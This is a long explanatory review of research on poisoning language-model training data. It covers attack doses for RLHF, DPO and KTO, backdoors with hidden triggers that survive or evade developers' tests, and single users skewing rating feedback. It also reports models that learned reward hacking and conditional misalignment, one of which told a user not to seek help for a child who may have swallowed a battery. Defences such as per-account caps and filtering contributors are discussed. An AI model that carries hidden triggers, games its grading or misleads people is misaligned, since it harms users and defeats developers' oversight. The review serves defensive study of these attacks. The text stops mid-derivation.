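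When there are already $\bar n$ clean pairs, they prove a ceiling on the number the attacker must add under RLHF. For conversations with a single answer, it is

$$n_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2\bar n\,\lVert\omega\rVert}{\xi}\right\rceil$$

The ceiling grows in proportion to the clean set because, in the worst case, every clean pair opposes the attacker. Attacks have needed far fewer poisoned pairs in practice. With weights of length 1, the ceiling is more than seven poisoned pairs per clean one, but Rando and Tramèr succeeded by poisoning one pair in twenty.

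For DPO, the researchers prove a floor as well as a ceiling. The floor is

$$n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil - \bar n$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the weights of the target model and the reference model, and $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance, meaning how close to the target counts as success. A target further from the reference model requires more poisoned pairs. But the floor subtracts every clean pair, as though all of them helped the attacker. If $\lambda = 1$, the distance is 10 and the tolerance is negligible, the attacker needs at least 360 poisoned pairs with no clean data and at least 60 with 300 clean pairs. With 360 or more clean pairs, the floor no longer guarantees that the attacker needs any poisoned pairs.

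To compare the two methods, Nika and colleagues divide a version of the DPO floor by the RLHF ceiling, which gives a number $\kappa$ such that $n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \ge \kappa\, n_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$. Because $\kappa$ grows with the distance between the attacker's target and the reference model, they conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as that distance increases.

The theorem is compatible with the experiments, in which DPO was at least as easy to poison, although it appears to contradict them. In the example with 300 clean pairs, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and both methods use the same features, the reward weights have length 1 and $\kappa$ is about 0.03. Under the theorem, an attack on DPO could then need only 3% as many pairs as an attack on RLHF. The theory also assumes that the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for the poisoned reward model. This leaves out PPO's main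 protection, which is that a real chatbot must first produce the harmful answers by chance. The theory doesn't cover attacks that only flip labels, which Nika and colleagues leave to future work.

### Small doses at two stages

Fine-tuning demonstrations and preference pairs often come from different sources. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker poisons both. The experiments used Llama-3 8B and the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3.

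The fine-tuning set had 24,500 demonstrations, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. In a poisoned demonstration, the request included the trigger and the model complied. The researchers express the fine-tuning dose as a share of the 4,500 refusals, so 0.5% means about 23 examples and 2% means 90, which is less than 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set. For the preference stage, they added the same trigger to some prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and reversed the preference labels for those prompts. The counts of preference pairs below are based on an assumed size of 42,537 pairs for this dataset, the figure Pathmanathan and colleagues give.

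After fine-tuning alone, 90 poisoned demonstrations made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero in every model. A developer who tested the finished model would have seen no sign of the backdoor, even if they had known the trigger and used it.

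The next table shows how the two doses combined under DPO in the smallest Qwen model.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (4% of refusals) | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | about 640 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| 0 | about 850 (2%) | 100% |
| 90 (2% of refusals) | about 210 (0.5%) | 60.8% |
| 23 (0.5% of refusals) | about 425 (1%) | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and last rows as equal budgets because 0.5% and 1% add up to 1.5%, but these are percentages of different datasets. The combined attack used about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO attack about 640, so splitting the poison between the stages gave a higher success rate with 30% fewer examples. The balance between the stages also matters, since quadrupling the poisoned demonstrations did not make up for halving the poisoned pairs.

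Under DPO, an attack could therefore succeed by poisoning only the preference data, if enough pairs were poisoned. With PPO, the fine-tuning demonstrations had to be poisoned too. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs, about 2,130, had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean, and 90 poisoned demonstrations had almost none when the preference data was clean. Combining the two sharply raised the success rate in the larger models. In Llama-3 8B, even 23 poisoned demonstrations were enough for the trigger to produce clearly more harmful answers, as long as 5% of the preference pairs were also poisoned.

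The evidence on the smallest model is inconsistent. Sanderson and colleagues describe Qwen3 1.7B as entirely resistant under PPO, even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, but they also label a chart of successful PPO attacks with that model's name.

The PPO result fits the explanation that a chatbot must produce harmful answers before a poisoned reward model can reinforce them. After poisoned fine-tuning, the chatbot already tends to comply when a prompt contains the trigger. This may also explain part of Rando and Tramèr's success with 5% poisoned data, because their fine-tuning data was poisoned too. However, they reported that using clean fine-tuning data makes no difference, which conflicts with the newer result. The two studies used different models, fine-tuning data and measures of success, any of which could explain the conflict.

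Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who use different triggers and don't know about each other, which worked much less well than using the same trigger at both stages. They poisoned 1% of the refusals in Llama-3 8B's fine-tuning data (45 examples) with one trigger and 1% of the DPO pairs (about 425) with another. A clean reward model, which gives more harmful answers lower scores, gave ordinary answers an average of 1.14. The average fell to 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. When the second attacker instead poisoned 3% of the pairs used for PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none. The strong combined attacks need the same trigger at both stages, so they require one attacker with access to both datasets or two who coordinate.

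The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor planted during fine-tuning but doesn't remove it. Their two-stage experiments don't fully establish this, because every successful attack used poisoned preference data. None showed a backdoor becoming active again after clean preference training.

A three-stage experiment tested that sequence more directly by putting Llama-3 8B through fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, with 5% of the PPO preference pairs poisoned. When the fine-tuning data was poisoned and the DPO data was clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned PPO stage did not revive it. When the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor persisted through PPO whether or not the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. More poisoned pairs in the PPO stage might still have revived the backdoor after clean DPO.

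## One user rating a model's answers

The weakest attacker is an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Several developers train on these ratings, so anyone with an account can add to the training data.

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel and colleagues tested what one such user could achieve. Their attacker gives a thumbs-up to a false or unsafe answer and a thumbs-down to a sound one. The attacker tried to make the model produce invented facts about fictional animals, false financial news and insecure code.

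The attacker must first get the model to produce a bad answer. That requirement protected Rando and Tramèr's chatbots during PPO, but it was easy to meet here because the attacker chooses the prompts. Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, produced the wanted answer in 68% of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and GPT-5 in 43%. But none of the wanted answers was something a chatbot would normally refuse to write. An attacker who wanted to reward dangerous instructions might have more trouble getting the model to produce them in the first place.

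### What 200 ratings did

The standard training set held 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback and stood in for honest users' ratings. Hillel and colleagues built this set to simulate a product's logs and did not attack a live service.

They trained mainly with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up data. Its loss is

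$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\sigma\!\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0(x)\right]\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $z_0(x)$ measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have moved from the reference model's overall. A thumbs-up makes the rated answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. The pull is strongest when the term in square brackets is zero, which is true of every answer when training begins. A malicious rating therefore starts with the same force as an honest one, and nothing in the loss depends on who gave it.

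To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues first let the attacker write poisoned answers directly into the training set. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Preference training can evidently teach a model false claims as well as change its tone.

An attacker with only a user's powers did less well. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

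| Target | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals | 5% | 51% to 65% | little effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | little effect |
| Insecure code | not reported | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question offered two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 51% means the attack erased the model's strong preference for the truth without creating a clear preference for the falsehood. When the model answered in its own words, it went back to what it had said before the attack, even with sets of 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of open answers. The open-question tests also used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, so the form of the question may not explain the whole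 gap.

The exception was insecure code, where 200 malicious ratings led the model to leave out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already does than to override what it has learned. An attack on values would probably resemble the code attack more than the one about invented animals, since a model can already be blunt or tactful, cautious or reckless. This inference is based on one insecure habit in small models.

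### Fewer ratings, and a different training method

For financial news, the smallest number of malicious ratings with a statistically significant effect was 100. When the researchers mixed 100 malicious ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They propose that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attacker's because it concerns other subjects. Similarly, honest labels on unrelated pairs gave little protection in the analysis of label flips. Work on poisoned fine-tuning demonstrations, covered in the next section, has also found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

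However, the news result may overstate the attack's strength. The model picked the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning. Hillel and colleagues argue that this noisy starting point makes the test conservative, because the attack had to overcome it. It could equally mean that the model had no firm belief to overturn.

The attack carried over to DPO only weakly. With the same 2,000 examples about fictional animals, Hillel and colleagues report a rate of 11% on multiple choice (which may mean a rise of 11 points) and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but KTO reached 51% to 65% on the same multiple-choice test. Attackers who could write or relabel pairs have poisoned DPO far more effectively, so the weak result doesn't show that DPO is safe.

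The attacks did not noticeably harm the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across academic subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the direct-access attack and 62.9% after it. Scores also held steady after the rating attacks.

### Services that train on ratings

Rating an answer can add the whole conversation to ChatGPT's training data even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* reserves a similar right over rated conversations in its consumer products. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default but may use the ones they rate, and an organization can switch the rating buttons off. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its developer tool, lets the company use ratings to develop its machine learning technologies.

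These policies cover what a company may do with ratings, but not how much influence a rating has. Meta has published more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reward model that predicts whether a user of its chatbot will mark an answer with a heart. The researchers trained it on a million examples, of which 100,000 had received hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and hearts either 0.1 or 0.3.

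An attacker's 200 hearts would be at most 0.2% of the hearts in that set, and less if Meta sampled from a larger pool. The other two rewards would also counter a shift towards unhelpful or unsafe answers. Hillel and colleagues' experiment had neither protection, since ratings were its only training signal. But users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so 200 malicious hearts would equal the number that honest users leave on about 200,000 messages.

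Meta did little filtering. Han and colleagues tried removing hearts given to unsafe answers, but this barely helped, so they kept the adversarial examples in the set and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

Even a low-weighted signal changed the chatbot's habits. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. At the higher weight, the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. A pattern in user reactions can therefore affect a model even when those reactions are combined with other rewards, although this pattern came from a very large number of honest users.

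OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the likely causes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows that a broad change in a model's values can pass a large developer's pre-release tests.

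*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours. Each update draws on billions of tokens of interaction, and Cursor tests it for regressions before release. The volume of data would dilute one user's influence. But the short cycle would let an attacker see quickly whether an attempt had worked, and the tests might miss a single insecure habit if none of them checked for it.

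### Limits on each person's weight

The simplest defence against a single rater is to cap the number of ratings each account can contribute. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need at least ten accounts to reach the 100 ratings that first had a measurable effect on Zephyr, which would require a coordinated group or fake accounts. A developer could also look for accounts that rate unusually often. At the rate Meta observed, a typical user would need 200,000 messages to give 200 hearts, so an account with hundreds of ratings on a single subject should stand out.

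OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't mention such a cap, but the companies may still have one. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy. The company would therefore have to apply any cap before that step or keep another marker that links one person's ratings.

A developer can try to identify bad contributors instead of capping everyone. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this on sets of only 200 messages, each labelled safe or unsafe. Each contributor supplied about ten messages, and half the contributors were malicious. The method splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares the classifier's predictions for the remaining part with the contributors' labels. After repeating this for every part, it removes everyone whose labels disagree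 with the predictions too often. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages for three kinds of malicious contributor.

| Method | Reverse most labels | Mark everything safe | Submit only unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious people | 23% | 20% | 38% |
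| Remove both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Remove all malicious data, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Judging people as well as labels worked best against the first two kinds. The third kind is closest to Hillel and colleagues' attacker, who rewards bad answers. Every removal method did worse than ordinary training against this kind. Removing suspicious people gave the highest error, even though it removed 63% of the malicious data and nothing else. Ju and colleagues suspect that the classifier struggled because the set contained no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult type.

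Another approach is to have several people rate the same answer. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) used this to infer the correct labels even when most raters were malicious, as long as the malicious ones were consistent, because someone who reliably reverses every label still reveals the right one. Malicious raters who answered at random did more damage. In a private chat, however, only one person normally sees each answer, so a developer would have to show it to others to get more ratings.

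### Sincere praise for harmful answers

All these methods are harder to apply when honest users also reward bad answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied praise and complaints that users typed in their next message, not button presses, in real conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. For each collection, they compared 1,000 prompts whose answers users praised with 1,000 whose answers users complained about and 1,000 chosen at random.

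In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many users were trying to get around the model's safety training and used praise to encourage it to continue. GPT-4o-mini, which sorted the messages into praise, complaint or neither, classified only 55% to 60% of them correctly in tests, but the examples still show that such praise occurs.

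A user who is pleased to get a harmful answer and an attacker who wants the model to give more of them can give the same ratings. Han and colleagues found a similar bias on a much larger scale. Their reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals because users seldom give hearts to refusals. An attacker who wants a less cautious chatbot would be harder to spot than one promoting an invented animal, because many honest users would be pushing the model in the same direction.

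If another model decides which feedback to trust, it could throw away valuable honest feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected real complaints that had helped a model fix a problem it couldn't fix alone. A strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in only 34% to 54% of cases. These percentages are uncertain because the automated check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations.

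Mistaken praise can badly damage a model that learns from one person. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small Qwen3 models 30 tasks a day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from a simulated user's reactions. In an online shopping test, one version of that judge counted polite thanks as approval, and three of five models collapsed after training on failed attempts on the first night. In a customer service test, a later version classified the reactions correctly, but the customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. They thanked it anyway, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. No one was attacking these models, and a cap on each user's ratings wouldn't have protected them, because a single user's reactions determined which attempts each model learned from.

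## Poisoned demonstrations mixed with clean ones in fine-tuning

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) put 100 mislabelled demonstrations into a fine-tuning set of about 5,000. A model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on this set, classed negative texts as positive 92.8% of the time if they contained a phrase the researchers had chosen, even on 13 tasks absent from training. When the 100 demonstrations were labelled correctly, the figure was 55.6%.

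That experiment couldn't show whether 100 examples were enough because they made up 2% of the set or because there were 100 of them. Distinguishing the two requires keeping the poisoned examples fixed while changing the clean data, as two later papers did. In one, a hundredfold increase in clean data made almost no difference to the attack. In the other, poisoned examples that had little effect by themselves produced a working backdoor only after the researchers added clean data.

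### A hundred times as much clean data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker, who might be a contractor writing some of the demonstrations, wants the model to comply whenever a request contains a trigger.

The fine-tuning sets contained three kinds of demonstration: poisoned ones, which gave harmful answers to harmful requests that included the trigger; clean refusals of harmful requests without the trigger; and ordinary answers to harmless requests. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, going through each set once, and repeated every setting five times. They also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

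For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about equally often at all three set sizes. It took more poisoned examples to succeed on GPT-3.5 than on Llama. The reasons are hard to identify because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

The clearest figures come from a second test on GPT-3.5, in which the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. Similarly, Sanderson and colleagues found that 90 poisoned demonstrations in a set of 24,500 were enough to produce a strong backdoor before preference training began.

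The backdoors were well hidden. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. It still refused 93% of requests that contained a different phrase resembling the trigger.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows the same pattern over a narrower range for a different kind of attack, in which poisoned examples make a model reveal its other training examples. As the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, with 100 of them poisoned, the share revealed nearly word for word stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% on one dataset and close to 6% on another.

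### Clean data that doesn't compete with the poison

In the harmful-request test, Souly and colleagues always used exactly as many clean refusals as poisoned demonstrations. A set of 100,000 with 100 poisoned demonstrations therefore had 100 refusals and 99,800 harmless exchanges. As the sets grew, almost all the added examples were about other subjects and gave the model no guidance on harmful requests, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a developer added 10,000 refusals.

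The German test partly fills this gap. Its clean examples were all ordinary questions with English answers, so all the added data demonstrated the attacked task done correctly. The number of poisoned examples needed still stayed between 50 and 90. But no clean example in either test contained the trigger, so none contradicted the attacker's rule.

Clean data aimed at the unwanted behavior can work much better against it than ordinary clean data. Souly and colleagues backdoored two GPT-3.5 models with 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000, then fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these corrective examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%, whereas nearly 10,000 ordinary examples in the original set had failed to prevent the backdoor. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrective examples came after the poison instead of alongside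 it.

An attacker can also poison a task that the clean data leaves out. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model include a particular year, animal, place or person in its poems. The task itself served as the trigger, so the attack needed no trigger phrase. Across 16 versions of the attack, an average of 38.8% of poems included the planted content, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the version that worked best on each. The planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on other tasks.

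Ten examples were far less effective when Sun and colleagues trained all of a model's weights than when they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The average success rate was 4.7% with full training and 43.1% with LoRA. They suggest that full training spreads the poison's influence more thinly. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may account for part of the gap.

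### Learning rate and order

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a large effect on how many poisoned examples an attack needed. In the German test with 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate 16 times as high. The trend was the same for Llama. Lowering the rate can therefore protect a model somewhat. When Wan and colleagues cut theirs to a tenth, their attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, but accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell by 8 points.

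The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is therefore "near-constant" only for a given training procedure. Changing the learning rate may affect that number more than collecting a hundred times as much data.

The order of the examples also matters. In most of their runs, Souly and colleagues scattered the poison randomly through the set, which was also the most effective arrangement for the attacker. In separate runs on Llama, they put all the poison at the start or at the end. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor, and almost nothing was left of it after 100,000 clean examples. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more examples if the learning rate stayed constant. If the rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many real runs, the last examples had little influence.

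Order mattered when there were few poisoned examples. Twenty could leave a backdoor when they came before the harmless training but not when they came after it. The harmless training seems to have made the model harder to poison without fully erasing a backdoor that was already there. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the difference.

### How slowly the dose grows

To describe the relation between dose and set size, Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple equations that fit the data. For Llama it found

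$$A = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $A$ is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the set and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, which moves the success rate closer to its ceiling of 86%. Taking logarithms twice gives the dose needed for a chosen success rate:

$$k = \frac{\ln\ln n \;-\; \ln\ln(0.86/A)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

The equation depends on the size of the set, $n$, only through $\ln\ln n$, which grows extremely slowly. The table shows what the equation predicts for a success rate of 80%.

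| Size of the set | Poisoned examples needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.034% |

The equation for GPT-3.5 has a similar form, $A = (2/n)^{0.9^{k}}$. It predicts doses of 32 to 37, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding of the 0.9 may explain the gap, since 0.95 would give doses of 65 to 76.

These equations summarize three set sizes and shouldn't be extrapolated much beyond them. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations lead the search to a different formula. The evidence supports very slow growth up to 100,000 examples but doesn't establish a law.

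They also studied pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. The trigger was supposed to make a model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

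Making a model produce gibberish is very different from changing its values, and fine-tuning after pretraining may remove the backdoor. In a smaller-scale test, Souly and colleagues checked whether it does, using a model that had learned during pretraining to switch to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples aimed at that behavior brought the attack's success close to zero.

### Clean data that hides bad behavior

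In all these experiments, the poison would presumably have worked without any clean data, and the only question was how much the clean data weakened it. Clean data can also change when the bad behavior appears. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that reckless advice in a prompt had caused in Gemini.

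Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. On standard test questions, none of the model's answers were misaligned. When the researchers gave the same questions a maritime theme, some answers were misaligned, up to 8.7% on a question about being bored on a fishing trip.

A second test mixed insecure computer code with helpful chat. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The model had learned from the helpful chat not to misbehave on ordinary questions, so a developer who asked only those would have thought it safe.

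### Clean data that makes the poison work

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that has little or no effect when a model trains on it alone, but produces a backdoor when the training set also includes clean examples of the same kind. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their first experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's habits, even from text unrelated to them. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model wrote lists for other users without the instruction. They then fine-tuned fresh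 copies of the model and asked them everyday questions.

A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the question included the trigger name, and never when it included another name or none. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned lists.

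The second experiment, which uses no teacher model, builds on earlier work in which GPT-4.1 adopted a nineteenth-century persona after training on archaic bird names from an 1838 book. In Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples, a user with a particular name, the trigger, asks for a bird species and gets one of these archaic names. In the clean examples, other users get names from the same book that are still in use. Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to the trigger name after training on 600 poisoned examples alone, and in 71.9% after training on the same examples plus 20,000 clean ones.

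The bird percentages are probably too high, because the AI judge was lenient. When a person reviewed 220 answers that the judge had counted, 55.5% showed a coherent persona, and a stricter reviewer accepted fewer. The reviewed answers came from related runs on Gemma, so the right correction for other runs is uncertain. Even if the true rates were half as high, the increase would be large.

The third experiment is the most closely related to values. It used a dataset of small tasks in which the assistant reward hacks, meaning it exploits the way its work will be graded, for example by stuffing a definition with keywords. Each poisoned example had a system message that openly asked for this behavior. Developers use such messages, called inoculation prompts, to teach a model to behave this way only when asked. The clean examples were the untrained model's honest answers to other tasks from the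 dataset, under an ordinary system message.

Every training set in this experiment had 970 examples, so sets with more clean examples had fewer poisoned ones. When all 970 were poisoned, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 194 were poisoned. In one answer, the model told a user to wait and not call anyone about a four-year-old who might have swallowed a button battery. Under the ordinary system message, the misalignment rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

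The table compares these results and adds a fourth experiment, on a small network that reads handwritten digits.

| Experiment | Poison alone | Effect with trigger | Best mixture | Effect with trigger | Same model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, German answers | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 and 100,000 clean | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names, old-fashioned persona | 600 | 8.1% | 600 and 20,000 clean | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
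| Reward hacking, misaligned answers | 970 | 6.7% | 194 and 776 clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 500 and 9,000 clean | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The reward-hacking effect is by far the smallest, and part of it comes from how the researchers measured it. They tested each model after every pass through the data and reported the worst result. Models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by this measure, about one percentage point above the untrained model. That increase is far too small to explain a rate of 15.7%.

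For a fixed total number of examples, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the share of poisoned examples increased. With 30,000 number lists, no model answered in German when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% were poisoned. The height of the peak is therefore uncertain, but the rise and fall appeared both times.

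### Ruling out longer training

Training on a larger set for the same number of passes takes more steps, and those extra steps could explain why the poison worked. Clarke and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

They trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and it still never answered in German. They then trained it on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. It never answered in German more than 4% of the time, and did so about as often with unfamiliar names as with the trigger name. In another test, the model saw 50,000 poisoned lists and a million clean ones once each, over about the same number of steps. It answered in German 84% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating the poisoned lists either.

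For the bird names, the researchers cut the poison from 600 examples to 100 while keeping the number of steps and the total number of examples the same. The persona rate in Gemma-3-4b fell from 77.3% to 7.7%. In the other two experiments, every run had the same number of steps, so extra steps can't explain the results. The researchers didn't repeat the check for every intermediate amount of clean data, but they covered the largest mixtures, where the effect was strongest.

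The effect depended heavily on the kind of clean data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. General instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either. In the reward-hacking experiment, the original clean data gave 15.7%, a general instruction dataset gave 9.7%, and a dataset of math word problems gave 6.0%, slightly below the poison alone. Removing the trigger name from every example also removed the effect in all nine settings they tried.

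### The smallest dose that worked

No amount of clean data helps the attack if there is too little poison. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered in German after training on 100,000 clean lists and different numbers of poisoned ones.

| Poisoned lists | Share of the set | German answers with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
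| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The minimum of about 500 is specific to this experiment. Gemma-3-4b needed a few thousand poisoned lists. In the bird experiment, 200 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had a strong effect, and the reward-hacking experiment used 194. Number lists presumably need more because each one carries only a faint trace of the German instruction.

The minimum also seems to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model learns from in each training step. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, training in batches of 64 or fewer produced no German. Batches of 128 or 256 produced some, though not in every run. A batch of around 200 contains one poisoned list on average. Adding a very large number of clean lists could therefore still weaken the effect of a small number of poisoned ones. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000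 cut the highest rates from 10% and 24% in two runs to 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate held up even among 400,000 clean ones.

Souly and colleagues' attacks had no such requirement. Their German test trained GPT-3.5 on one example at a time, so almost none of the training steps contained poison, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were still enough. The difference may be that their poisoned examples contained actual German, so each one clearly showed the model what to produce.

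### Why contrast helps the attacker

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple statistical model. In every poisoned example, either the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or the trigger could account for the trait. Because the two always appear together, the poisoned examples can't show which one goes with the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they rule out the task and leave the trigger as the explanation.

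The mathematics starts from ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalizes large changes. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, $b_1$ the part that the model credits to the task, and $b_2$ the part it credits to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and no clean ones, training minimizes

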